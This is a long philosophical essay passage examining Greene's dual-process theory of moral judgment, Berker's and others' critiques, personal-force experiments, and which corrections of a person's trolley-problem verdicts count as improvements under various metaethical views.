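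More recent research has not strengthened the theory. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) reports that people under heavy load made more outcome-based choices in dilemmas about whether to act, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found no association between intelligence and preference for outcome-based verdicts in three studies with 675 people. The theory is hard to support partly because someone's verdict on a trolley case is a poor guide to how they reached it. In *The Decision Process Scale*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) therefore developed separate questionnaires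 to measure how much people rely on rules, cost–benefit reasoning, intuition and deliberation. This allows for someone who deliberates carefully about rules or compares numbers of lives intuitively.

### Rules of thumb that misfire

Even if Greene were right that duty-based verdicts are automatic, it would take a further argument to show that they are mistaken. One possible argument compares them with well-known factual errors.

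Kahneman and Tversky described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and very bright, and who cared about discrimination as a philosophy student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People seem to have replaced a hard question about probability with an easier one about which description sounds like Linda. Such shortcuts are called *heuristics*, and they work well enough to be useful.

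In *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013) considers whether duty-based morality is a shortcut of the same kind. On this view, only consequences ultimately matter. Rules against killing or in favor of free speech usually lead to good consequences, so people do well to follow them, but sometimes they lead to bad ones. Helen's refusal to push the man would be such a case, resulting in the loss of four lives. Her reasons for refusing might be no better than those of a lawyer who has to defend his client whatever the client has done.

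Berker objects that we cannot call a heuristic's output mistaken without knowing the right answer. We know that people are wrong about Linda because the laws of probability settle the question independently of anyone's impression of her. To know that Helen is wrong about the footbridge, we would have to know that she ought to push the man, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Sunstein concedes that the psychological findings are neither necessary nor sufficient to show that duty-based morality is a heuristic, and that only a moral argument could show this. He still thinks the findings may weaken our confidence in some intuitions and give us reason to examine them.

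The word "heuristic" can also be applied to verdicts based on costs and benefits. If a heuristic replaces a hard question with an easy one, counting deaths is a good candidate, since "Which number is smaller?" is much easier to answer than "What may I do to this man for the sake of those five?" Kahane notes that the automatic responses behind duty-based verdicts appear to be more complex than a simple weighing of costs and benefits, since they are sensitive to what people intend and how they cause harm. None of this shows that Helen is right.

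The Linda problem is still a useful model of a slip. Nearly everyone who makes the mistake already accepts that a part cannot be larger than the whole, and can see that their answer conflicts with this principle when someone explains it. If Helen believed that rules against killing matter only because of their consequences, she would be in the same position and could correct her verdict without learning any psychology.

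### Problems that nobody has practiced for

Greene's own argument tries to avoid assuming any moral answers. He published it in 2014 in an article also called *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*. In Dale's reconstruction it goes like this:

1. When we face an unfamiliar problem, we should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic reactions.
2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar.
3. Automatic emotional processing generates duty-based verdicts, and conscious reasoning generates outcome-based ones.
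4. So when we face an unfamiliar moral problem, we should trust outcome-based verdicts more than duty-based ones.

The first premise is plausible. Greene says that automatic reactions get their information from only three sources. Genes can give us a fear of snakes, culture can make us fear guns even if guns have never harmed us, and personal experience can teach a child to fear a hot stove after touching it. If none of these has prepared us for a problem, it would take something like a miracle for our first reaction to be reliably right. Greene's examples of unfamiliar problems include climate change, global terrorism and trolley dilemmas. He does not claim that we should never make duty-based judgments.

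Dale asks what counts as an unfamiliar problem. Greene defines it as one with which we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience", such as learning to drive. But a learner already knows how to judge distance and coordinate her hands and eyes. She has probably ridden in cars since she was a baby, and if culture can teach people to fear guns, it can surely teach them something about traffic. Driving is therefore familiar if a little relevant experience is enough, while almost every problem is unfamiliar if any novelty is enough, because we never face exactly the same decision twice. Dale finds no satisfactory line between these extremes and concludes that we should drop the concept of unfamiliarity.

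That seems too strong, since many useful concepts have vague boundaries, and a first driving lesson is less familiar than a hundredth. But the footbridge case is a problem for Greene even if we allow familiarity to be vague. He lists personal violence among the age-old problems that our reactions equip us to handle, and pushing a man to his death is personal violence. Greene answers that the case is bizarre because violence against an innocent person is the only way to achieve a much greater good. So whether Helen's situation is familiar depends on whether we describe it as "a man wants to push someone off a bridge" or "one death will prevent five".

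To judge whether Helen's experience is "inadequate" for the footbridge case, we would need to know whether the reactions it gave her are good ones, so Berker's objection applies again. Greene suggests that if two people agree on the facts but disagree about what to do, at least one of them has an automatic reaction that has gone wrong, and both should distrust their intuitions until they know which. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't favor the outcome-based side. People disagree about throwing the switch as well as about pushing, and Thomson's change of mind about the bystander shows that someone can reason about a case for decades and still not settle it.

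The third premise depends on the evidence already discussed. If outcome-based verdicts were nearly always reasoned and duty-based ones nearly always automatic, we could use the content of a verdict to tell how someone had reached it. The gap of about four points in a hundred is too small for that. This leaves only the first premise, which gives Helen a reason to think carefully about strange cases but doesn't predict what she will conclude.

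### Whether intuitions can be well trained

The philosopher Peter Railton defends automatic reactions by arguing that people learn them, often well. He imagines a defense attorney in a murder trial who has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She feels she should drop her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart, and wins. She could not have explained her reasons at the time, but her feeling drew on years of experience with people. Chess masters similarly see good moves without considering the bad ones. Railton also cites evidence from neuroscience that the learning systems behind such feelings are flexible and take in a great deal of information.

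Railton applies this to a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which an adult brother and sister decide to have sex once, using several kinds of birth control, and come to no harm. People condemn them but struggle to explain why, which can make the reaction look foolish. Railton replies that the siblings took a serious risk with their relationship, and that people may have sensed this even if they couldn't put it into words. If he is right, Helen's inability to explain why pushing is worse than throwing a switch is not a sign that she is mistaken.

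In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene agrees that intuitions can be smart and says that his disagreement with Railton is one of emphasis. He makes two main points in reply.

The learning behind these responses is flexible, and may be subtle, but you can't change the responses at the moment of decision. Greene writes that you can override your horror at the thought of pushing the man, but you can't make it disappear.

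Learning also needs good data and a good trainer. The data are good if the cases someone learned from resemble the ones she now has to judge. Fishing in the Caribbean, for example, is poor preparation for ice fishing in Manitoba. The trainer, which need not be a person, is good if it rewards what we in fact value. Greene thinks bad training is the main danger in disputes between groups, because each group trains its members to share its own outlook. He thinks bad data are the main danger in philosophers' thought experiments. In ordinary life, pushing people off high places hurts them and helps nobody. In the footbridge case, pushing someone saves others, so the horror we feel may give, in Greene's phrase, "the right answers to the wrong questions".

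This argument is better than the one about unfamiliar problems because it identifies what could have gone wrong in Helen's case. But it assumes that her training taught her only which acts tend to have bad results. If her parents also taught her not to use another person's body as a tool, the footbridge case is a clear instance of what she learned, even though the circumstances are odd. Greene's second condition also refers to our values, so whether Helen had a good trainer depends partly on what she cares about, which we can't learn by timing her answers.

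### When an automatic verdict is a slip

A verdict isn't a slip just because it is fast. A fluent speaker who instantly recognizes an ungrammatical sentence is usually right by her own standards, and so is a bystander who immediately jumps in after a drowning child. Most people would decide just as quickly to lie to a murderer looking for his victim, and nobody suggests that they should distrust this verdict because it was fast.

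A quick verdict is a slip if the person takes it back when she has time to apply the standards she already holds. An AI judge could test for this much as Bago and De Neys did, by asking Helen for her first reaction and then for her answer after reflection. It should not tell her about Greene's theory in between, since that could give her a new standard. It also should not assume that her answer will change in a particular direction. If reflection makes some people pay more attention to moral rules, the slip may be a hasty decision to push.

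Helen's feelings are a poor guide to the result. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the right answer about Linda, but that a little creature in his head kept shouting that she couldn't just be a bank teller. The feeling stayed after he had withdrawn the verdict. Helen might likewise decide that she ought to push the man and still feel sick at the thought. She might also keep her verdict against pushing him and feel just as sick, and the sickness wouldn't show whether the verdict was right.

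Many people do keep the verdict. Greene himself says that most people do not override their reaction to the footbridge. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, participants who had to wait and consider both sides were less likely than the rest to treat the two trolley cases alike. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that few people reversed their footbridge verdict after a week. The pooled experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because a small average change could result from larger changes in opposite directions. We would need to follow individuals to know how many withdraw their first answer.

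Greene's point about bad data does suggest asking Helen whether she accepts the case as described. She may refuse to push because she doubts that one man's body would stop a trolley, or because she suspects that the five would jump clear, though the case rules out both possibilities. If she would approve of pushing once she took the description at face value, her first reaction was to a different case, and correcting it repairs a slip. If she accepts every detail and still refuses, she is no longer relying on her first reaction alone, and the AI judge should record her answer as a considered verdict.

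## The argument that duty-based verdicts respond to irrelevant features

Suppose Helen has had time to think, accepts every detail of the footbridge case, and still refuses to push the man. A critic can ask what she is reacting to, regardless of how fast she reacted or where the reaction came from. If she would drop the man through a trap door but not push him, the pushing itself seems to bother her, even though he dies either way. Berker rejects this argument but considers it the best one Greene and Singer have.

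### The argument in four steps

Berker sets it out like this:

1. The emotional processing behind duty-based intuitions responds to whatever makes a harm personal rather than impersonal.
2. Whatever makes a harm personal rather than impersonal is morally irrelevant.
3. So the emotional processing behind duty-based intuitions responds to morally irrelevant features.
4. So duty-based intuitions, unlike outcome-based ones, have no genuine normative force.

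In Greene's early brain-scan studies, a harm counted as "personal" only if it involved more than deflecting an existing threat. The philosopher Frances Kamm had already invented a case that is a problem for step 1 on this definition. Five people are sitting on a giant lazy Susan in the path of a trolley. You can push it to swing them clear, but it will ram and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, which is an outcome-based verdict, although you would be starting a new threat that kills a particular person. Greene has accepted that his definition fails.

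Berker doubts that a better definition will be easy to find. Greene's drew on Thomson's 1985 solution to the trolley problem, and Kamm had devised the turntable as a counterexample to that solution. Saying exactly what triggers duty-based verdicts may therefore be as hard as solving the trolley problem, and Berker says we can't be sure that step 1 is true until someone has done it. This seems to ask too much of the critic. A lawyer can show that race influenced a jury without having a complete theory of how juries decide. But a critic who wants to dismiss duty-based verdicts in general, as step 4 does, needs to know much more about what causes them.

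Step 2 looks plausible if "personal" just means "with one's own hands". But Greene defines a personal harm as one in which the agent starts a new threat, and many people think it matters whether you start a threat or redirect one. Berker accuses Greene of a "shell game" because Greene sorts the cases by the stricter definition, then uses the looser one when he declares the difference irrelevant.

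Even if steps 1 to 3 are right, step 4 doesn't follow until someone has examined outcome-based intuitions in the same way. A defender of duties may say those intuitions overlook something important, for example that the one and the five are separate people, so a gain to some does not make up for a loss to another.

Berker's most serious worry is that the brain research plays no role in the argument. The argument is just as good without the word "emotional" in steps 1 and 3, and it would be just as good if a single faculty produced both sorts of verdict. It needs only a claim about which features people respond to and a claim about which features matter, and no brain scan could establish the second.

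Greene agrees that his argument needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science useless. In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), a circulated work in progress, he gives the example of juries in death-penalty cases. Research indicates that the defendant's race affects their decisions. If race ought to be irrelevant, some of those decisions are unfair. The research can't supply the premise about race, but without the research we might not know that juries were violating that premise. Greene is right about this, and his point is compatible with Berker's complaint about brain scans, because the evidence about juries comes from their decisions. Greene also says that his theory of moral judgment could be well supported without neuroscience.

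### Hands, poles and trap doors

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested whether a feature they call *personal force* helps explain what people object to in the footbridge case. An agent uses personal force when the force that directly acts on the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Pushing someone with your hands or with a pole counts. Shooting him or releasing a lever that drops a weight on him doesn't, because an explosion or gravity supplies the force.

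The researchers approached people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one version of the footbridge case. In it, a man called Joe could push a workman off the bridge with his hands, push him with a pole, or drop him through a trap door by means of a switch, which was either next to the workman or far away. People rated how acceptable this would be on a nine-point scale. The ratings did not differ reliably between hands and pole, or between the near and the distant switch. But people thought it worse to use the pole than the nearby switch. If we picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who had read about the switch would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. So it seems to matter to people whether Joe uses his muscles, and much less whether he touches the man or stands close to him. (The paper mentions 620 participants, but the four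 groups add up to only 468.)

In a smaller online experiment with 91 people, someone could save five drowning swimmers only by lightening a speedboat, which meant getting rid of a passenger who couldn't swim. Participants rated each way of doing this on a scale where 1 means forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. Pushing him out, whether by hand or with an oar, averaged 2.3, and accelerating so that he tumbled off the back averaged 3.3. Removing the push made the act clearly more acceptable, but its average rating was still below permissible.

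Greene and his colleagues then asked whether personal force matters only when the victim's death is a means of saving the others. They reanalyzed ratings from *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, by Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), which covered 19 cases and used the same scale from 1 to 7.

| | Harm is a side effect | Harm is a means |
|---|---|---|
| Without personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 |
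| With personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 |

Personal force lowered the ratings when the agent harmed someone as a means, but made no reliable difference when the harm was a side effect. Only three cases combined personal force with harm as a means, so peculiarities of those three could have affected the result. But a separate experiment with 366 people produced a similar pattern. The only act they rated clearly lower than the others was deliberately pushing a man off a narrow bridge to get past him.

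The two sets of results disagree about whether using the victim as a means matters when nobody pushes him. In the 19 cases, it lowered ratings by about two thirds of a point. In the separate experiment, people rated the loop case, where the trolley must hit the man to stop, about the same as a version in which a heavy weight behind him would stop it anyway. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, accepts that using the victim as a means has a fairly weak effect even without personal force.

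The table gives a rough idea of how much a critic could achieve by persuading everyone to ignore personal force. The ordinary switch case belongs in the top left cell and the footbridge case in the bottom right, 1.33 points apart. About half of that gap is the difference between side effects and means when no personal force is involved, and personal force accounts for the other half. In the 42-country survey, approval fell by 9 points between the switch and the loop and by another 21 between the loop and the footbridge, so a larger share of the gap was due to something other than using the man as a means. On either set of figures, part of the distinction between the cases would remain if people ignored personal force.

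Berker objected that many of the study's cases differed in more than the features under test, and that the researchers hadn't tried obvious alternatives, such as forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint, threatening to harm his family, or tricking him into stepping backwards. He also pointed out that people who doubted the plan would work in real life rated it as less acceptable, which suggests that some of them were judging a different case from the one described. He added that researchers can learn from a survey which verdicts people give, but not which of those verdicts are duty-based.

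Greene answered the point about realism convincingly. His team had asked people how they expected such a plan to turn out, and accounting for their answers reduced the difference between the switch and footbridge ratings by only about 10%. He also says that Berker's untested cases aren't counterexamples. Strictly speaking he is right, because his team claims only that personal force lowers people's ratings, not that nothing else does. But the cases matter for the debunking argument. If people condemn the man with the knife as strongly as the man who pushes, they may be objecting to forcing someone to his death for the benefit of others, which is much harder to call irrelevant.

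It is also unclear whether personal force affects the duty-based reaction, as step 1 requires. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* discusses a driver who could save others by swerving into an old lady, or into a scaffold that collapses and kills her. People would probably find hitting the scaffold more acceptable. This may be because they object less strongly to killing her that way, because they feel more drawn to saving the others, or both.

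The finding seems fairly solid. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a study by many laboratories found more outcome-based verdicts in the switch case than in the footbridge case in all 45 countries it covered. But Greene says personal force is only part of the explanation. Personal force can't explain, for example, why people recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, which requires no pushing.

### Whose premise is it?

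Greene thinks we don't ordinarily regard personal force as morally relevant. If a friend phoned from the trolley tracks for advice, he says, you wouldn't tell her that it depends on whether she would have to push the man or could use a switch. Berker agrees that it makes no moral difference whether one harms someone with bare hands or from a distance, and says no reasonable philosopher would deny this. He denies only that duty-based verdicts are based on this crude distinction.

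So the two sides share at least one version of step 2, but correcting Helen depends on whether she accepts it too. Suppose the claim is that it makes no moral difference whether a killer uses his muscles or a machine. If Helen believes this but her verdicts still depend on which one he uses, she has departed from her own standards, and someone who gets her to drop the verdict has corrected a slip. If only the critic believes it, dropping the verdict would revise her values. The psychological evidence could be the same in both cases. It can establish that the use of muscles influences her verdicts, but whether that influence is an error depends on the moral claim, so a corrector has to find out who accepts it.

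Before mentioning any trolley, the critic can ask Helen whether the manner of killing matters. If she says it doesn't, he can then ask her about pushing the man and about dropping him through a trap door. If she refuses to do either, personal force isn't what makes her refuse, and the critic can't use her first answer against her. If she would open the trap door but not push, her answers conflict, but she can resolve the conflict as easily by refusing to open the trap door as by agreeing to push.

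Helen may also have been thinking that a man who is being pushed can usually struggle, and that you can stop if he does. Greene and his colleagues mention the possible interaction between agent and victim as an alternative explanation of their results. If Helen says she had this in mind, her answer about muscles and machines was correct but incomplete, and there may be no conflict.

The situation is different when the feature is that the man's death is a means rather than a side effect. Greene suspects that our sensitivity to this "may simply reflect the limitations of our cognitive architecture". But many people accept the doctrine of double effect when they see it spelled out. If Helen is one of them, a critic who tells her that the distinction is irrelevant is asking her to give up a standard. He may have good arguments for this, but he can't present her giving it up as a correction of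 how she applied her standards.

Greene has compared his opponents to Alice, who thinks she likes witty men but really likes tall ones. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, points out that this comparison no longer works. Alice would probably agree that height should not influence her so much, and if duty-based verdicts depended only on personal force, the people who give them would be in the same position. But Greene now accepts that these verdicts also depend on whether the victim is a means, as defenders of duties have said all along. He has therefore changed his objection, and now says that defenders of duties chase their intuitions, adjusting their general principles to fit what they already feel about cases.

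His evidence for this was that the order of the cases influenced philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, a result that Schwitzgebel and Cushman later failed to replicate. Lott's own objection is that philosophers have other defenses of the doctrine besides its fit with their intuitions. Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms a person as a means treats him as material for his own plans, which is a particularly bad way to treat a free and equal person. Ralph Wedgwood argued that a person's agency is more involved in the results she intends than in those she merely foresees, so she has more reason not to intend a bad result. Lott doesn't claim that either argument succeeds, but if one does, we have a reason to accept the doctrine wherever our intuitions come from. If none does, we should be suspicious of the doctrine anyway, so the psychology again makes no difference.

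This is too quick in one respect, because most people have no argument like Quinn's, and a person who relies on a bare intuition may well want to know what prompts it. Lott accepts that research may reveal that some of our judgments depend on features that are irrelevant "by the judger's own lights", and gives personal force as an example. He thinks of this as a discovery about our lack of self-awareness, but it is also what a corrector needs to know to identify a slip.

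Greene recognizes that someone could say the jury research challenges nobody's values and only shows where we fail to apply them. He wants science to do more, so he offers a case that he thinks does challenge people's values. Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart, later fall in love, and take care not to have children. Many people are inclined to condemn them. Greene says that this inclination evolved to prevent birth defects, which are not at issue here, and that if we have no other reason to condemn them, we should not. Lott replies that the last condition is enough to support the conclusion without the evolutionary history. If we look for a reason to condemn Joe and Jane and find none, we ought to stop, whatever the origin of the inclination, and that origin doesn't remove any reason we do find.

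One of Greene's two examples is a slip, and the other calls for a revision. Jurors who sincerely believe that race should not matter violate their own standard when it affects their verdicts. Someone who thinks that sex between siblings is wrong in itself, whether or not it leads to children, is not violating any standard of her own, and Greene would be asking her to adopt one of his.

Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell (2012), in *On the Normative Significance of Experimental Moral Psychology*, defend a more modest version of the argument. They think research can indicate that we draw a moral distinction on the basis of an irrelevant difference. They argue that Greene's findings, if accurate, undermine attempts to reconcile the opposite verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases but don't debunk duty-based morality. This version is stronger because it omits step 4. If only an irrelevant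 difference separates two cases, we should judge them alike, but we need a further argument to determine whether both acts are permissible or both are wrong.

Kumar and Campbell's argument still has to show that the irrelevant difference explains why the verdicts differ. If about half of the gap in the ratings has nothing to do with personal force, someone who decides to ignore personal force can still give different verdicts, perhaps with less confidence. The argument also depends on someone accepting that the difference is irrelevant. If Helen accepts this, the argument supports telling her that her verdicts conflict by her own standards. This is useful to know, but she still has to choose between the verdicts.

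### Which features people disown

How many slips such arguments identify depends on which features people regard as irrelevant once they notice them. Cushman, Young and Hauser looked at three principles. Under the action principle, harming someone by acting is worse than harming them by failing to act. Under the intention principle, as in the doctrine of double effect, harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. Under the contact principle, harm is worse if it involves physical contact with the victim.

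People's verdicts followed all three principles. When the researchers then asked them to justify judging two cases differently, participants generally appealed to the action and contact principles, but not to the intention principle.

People can state a principle without endorsing it. *The Philosopher in the Theater* (Cushman and Greene, 2011) reports that people who recognized that physical force had influenced their judgments often rejected it as morally irrelevant. One participant wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling", which had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that this view was "hard to justify now". This is a slip because the participant noticed the feature, rejected it as irrelevant, and took back the verdict without anyone supplying a new standard.

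Greene and Singer expect people who reject personal force as morally relevant to become more willing to push the man. Surprisingly, though, this participant seems to have become less willing to pull the line, deciding that pulling was worse than it had looked rather than that pushing was better. We can't infer from one remark what most people would do, but anyone who finds that personal force has been influencing her faces the same choice.

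People's answers about which features matter are useful only if they are reasonably stable. James Andow (2018), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, ran a series of experiments on whether the way a question is presented changes people's judgments of moral relevance, as it often changes their verdicts on acts. He thinks his results are not a strong defense of these judgments but do shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that framing distorts them.

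Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data point the other way on one question, because the case people had just seen affected whether they thought it better to harm someone face to face or impersonally. Many of them may never have thought about it. A sizeable minority preferred face to face, so they think that the manner of killing matters and that the impersonal way is worse. The premise that Berker thinks no reasonable philosopher would deny is therefore not quite universally accepted.

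### When a distinction becomes a bias

A critic can make a moral distinction look like a mistake by describing it in psychological terms. One example is the action principle, which holds that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions. In 1997 the United States Supreme Court upheld New York's ban on physician-assisted suicide, partly because it saw a significant difference between killing a patient and letting him die. Cushman and Greene find this distinction peculiar, because either way the patient's death depends on the doctor's choice and the patient wants it. They trace it to the way people understand events in general. If John rolls a ball into bowling pins and Jane merely lets a ball roll into them, people think John did more to make the pins fall and are more likely to say he meant to. Babies of six or seven months who see a hand always reach for the same ball expect it to keep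 doing so, but they form no expectation about a hand that always avoids the ball. Cushman and Greene think this tendency leads people to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions.

They may be right, but that does not yet show whether the distinction is a mistake. Jonathan Baron and his colleagues have found that people who regard actions as more causal than omissions are much more likely to judge actions worse, and that they give this as their reason. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than letting one happen will say that the psychologists have described her reason accurately. To show that she has made a slip, a critic would have to find that she accepts some principle on which the two are equally bad.

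Philosophers argued about a similar relabelling in the 1990s. Quinn had described two rescues to illustrate the difference between harming and not aiding. In the first, you can save either five people drowning in one place or one person drowning elsewhere. In the second, you can save the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. Most people think you may leave the single person to drown, but not that you may kill the man on the road.

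In *Philosophical Intuitions and Psychological Theory*, Tamara Horowitz (1998) proposed that Kahneman and Tversky's theory of choice might explain this difference. According to that theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. The man on the road is safe unless you drive over him, so his death looks like a loss. All six people in the water are already in danger, so saving any of them looks like a gain. If that is the whole explanation, people who distinguish harming from not aiding are responding to how the outcomes are framed, much like the people whose choices about the 600 patients depended on the wording.

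Kamm answered in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (1998) that fear of loss doesn't explain the distinction, because losing something is not the same as being harmed by someone, and failing to gain is not the same as not being helped. Suppose a healthy man is about to lose his legs to a falling beam, and you could hold it up but don't. He suffers a loss, but you haven't harmed him. Now suppose a sick man would recover if he received a parcel of medicine, and you steal it on its way to him. He only fails to gain, but it seems plain that you have harmed him. If our verdicts in such cases depend on whether you harmed someone or failed to aid him, fear of loss can't explain them.

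The two wordings of the choice about the 600 patients describe the same options, so no difference between the options could justify judging them differently. But the options in Quinn's rescue cases do differ, because in one case you kill a man. Anyone who calls that difference a frame assumes that it has no moral importance, which is the question in dispute. Helen can grant that a preference for the status quo influences her and still believe that it is worse to run a man over than to fail to rescue him.

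In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Peter Unger argued that many of our reactions to cases come from distorting psychological tendencies rather than from our deepest values, which he called our Basic Moral Values. In one of his cases, a man with a badly injured leg asks you to drive him to a hospital, and you refuse because his blood would ruin the seats of your vintage car. In another, you throw away a letter asking for a donation that would save children's lives. Most people condemn the first act and not the second, although more is at stake in the second and helping would cost less. Unger thought the man's need moves us because it is conspicuous.

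This could well be a slip, and it resembles Helen's difficulty about the pond and the famine. Probably few people would say that someone's need matters more because it is easy to see. If Helen agrees, and can find no other reason for treating the two cases differently, her judgments conflict with her own standards. She may find such a reason, for instance that the man is asking her in particular.

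Unger applied the same idea to trolley cases. He gave people a list of options, each resulting in fewer deaths than the one before. The last was to send a heavy man on roller skates into the trolley's path by remote control. He reported that people tended to accept this option when it was on the list but rejected it when it was the only alternative to doing nothing. He thought the longer list freed them from a distorting reaction.

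But the list could equally have distorted their judgment, by making the last step look like one more small gain in lives saved. Barak-Corren and Bazerman's participants, who compared two ways of stopping a boxcar, more often chose to do nothing. We would have to know a person's deepest values to tell which presentation brings them out. If Unger assumes that those values favor saving the most lives, he is relying on the claim that his cases were supposed to support. He could instead have shown people both presentations, asked which of their two answers they stood by, and asked them again the following week.

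## Which corrections each metaethical view accepts

An AI judge that tells Helen it has improved her verdict needs some idea of what makes one moral verdict better than another. That depends partly on *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. If there is a truth about the footbridge case that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, a better verdict is presumably one closer to it. If there is no such truth, "better" has to mean something else, and philosophers disagree about what.

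A correction is *neutral* across a set of views if every view in the set counts it as an improvement. Showing Helen her two answers about the kidney seems likely to qualify, but telling her to distrust a reaction because evolution gave it to her seems less likely to.

### Seven views

Objectivists, whom most philosophers call *realists*, hold that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the example of the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. This claim depends on Hitler's attitudes in one way, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But given what he did value, realists think he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thinks about it, even after reflection. *Non-naturalist* realists add that such truths can't be reduced to facts about the natural world. *Naturalist*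 realists think moral properties are natural properties, much as water is H2O.

On other views, moral truth depends on attitudes. Street's example is *constructivism*, which she has since defended. On this view, Helen has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has one would survive her bringing all her value judgments into reflective equilibrium. *Subjectivists*, in the simplest version, think that when Helen calls an act wrong, she is reporting her disapproval of it. *Relativists* think that a verdict is true or false only relative to some society's standards.

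*Expressivists* think that a moral verdict expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't report anything, not even the speaker's own feelings. Some, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, argue that we may still call verdicts true, and Street sets their position aside because she finds it so hard to place. Finally, *error theorists* think that when we make moral claims we try to describe facts and always fail, because there are no such facts. On the strongest version, which *Ethics Without Errors* discusses, every moral assertion is an error, even the assertion that it is wrong to torture babies for fun.

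The table shows when each view would count three changes to Helen's verdicts as improvements. In the last column, an AI judge discards her footbridge verdict because it depends on the man being used as a means, even though she thinks that matters.

| View | Repairing a slip | Dropping a verdict because evolution explains it | Dropping a verdict because of a feature she thinks relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
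| Non-naturalist realism | If her standards are right | If nothing but evolution explains why she holds it | If the feature doesn't matter |
| Naturalist realism | If her standards are right | If evolution didn't track the moral facts | If the feature doesn't matter |
| Constructivism | If her standard would survive reflection | Only if her other values condemn the origin | Only if she would disown the feature on reflection |
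| Simple subjectivism | No gain in truth | No | No |
| Relativism | If her standards match her society's | Only if her society's standards condemn the origin | If her society thinks the feature doesn't matter |
| Expressivism | More consistent, but not always better | Depends on the values of whoever is judging | Depends on the values of whoever is judging |
| Error theory | No gain in truth | One false belief fewer, whatever its origin | One false belief fewer, whatever it responds to |

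No view accepts all three changes unconditionally. Most of the conditions in the last column concern what is right and wrong, which metaethics can't settle. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, and W. D. Ross, who believed in several independent duties, were both objectivists, but they would have disagreed about the footbridge case. An expressivist may likewise think that using people as means is terrible or that it doesn't matter. For the constructivist and the subjectivist, the answer depends on Helen's own views. As long as she thinks the feature matters, and would still think so after reflection, they have no grounds for discarding her verdict.

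### The assumption behind evolutionary debunking

Greene and Singer use evolution against duty-based verdicts without saying what they take moral truth to be. Kahane argues that they can't avoid the question, because their argument depends on natural selection being an off-track process. This makes sense to an objectivist, who thinks there is a truth about the footbridge case that selection could have missed. But on an attitude-dependent view, our most basic concerns are the source of value, so it makes little sense to object that they came from a process that doesn't track an independent truth. Kahane therefore adds a premise that debunkers usually leave out, the *metaethical assumption* that objectivism gives the correct account of evaluative concepts and properties.

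Street's account of pain shows how an opponent can do without the assumption. Evolution explains why we think breaking our bones is bad. A realist has to ask whether this influence tracked the truth or distorted our view of it. A constructivist can accept whatever explanation scientists arrive at, and then ask whether the judgment holds up against our other judgments about value. It does, so breaking our bones is bad. On this view, the evolutionary origin of our starting attitudes does not discredit them.

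Kahane points out the odd consequence that a change of metaethics alone might oblige someone to give up a moral belief. Suppose Helen is a constructivist who accepts everything Greene says about the evolution of our horror at close-up violence. She can still believe that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. Then a book persuades her of objectivism. If the rest of the debunking argument is sound, she must now give up that belief, although she has learned nothing new about trolleys, evolution or killing. Kahane says such a change might also oblige someone to change her views about self-interest, or to move from a Kantian ethics to a utilitarian one.

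Conversely, an objectivist who lost her belief to the debunking argument could recover it by becoming a constructivist. Street avoids skepticism about value in much the same way, even though this looks like too easy a way to keep a belief.

Few people are certain of any metaethical view, which makes this somewhat less odd. Suppose Helen thinks there is a 40% chance that objectivism is true. If it is, the evolutionary story leaves her 50% confident that pushing is wrong, and if it isn't, she remains 90% confident. Her overall confidence should be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90%, or 74%. (Using 50% is a crude way to represent suspending judgment.) If she becomes somewhat more sympathetic to objectivism, she should become somewhat less confident that pushing is wrong. A corrector who is equally unsure about metaethics could not justify telling her to drop the verdict altogether.

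### Bernard Williams and the liberals

Kahane cites Bernard Williams, who opposed utilitarianism and rejected objectivism, as someone with no reason to be impressed by Greene and Singer. Williams also asked whether the history of a moral outlook can discredit it. Srinivasan explains in *Whistling a Thin Tune* that, for him, history vindicates a change of outlook only if people on both sides have reason to see it as an improvement. He thought the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's met this condition, because the later theory explains why the earlier one worked as well as it did. He thought the move from the hierarchy of the French monarchy to liberal equality did not. Liberal ideas did not necessarily prevail by argument, because defenders of the old order shared no aim with the liberals that would have given them a reason to convert.

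Williams concluded that our ethical outlook is not objective, but he wanted to reassure people who fear that its accidental history undermines it. Someone who is confident in equal rights despite that history is unlikely to be troubled to learn that their reaction to pushing someone off a footbridge also has an accidental history. That history also gives them no reason to become a utilitarian, since Singer's outlook has a history too.

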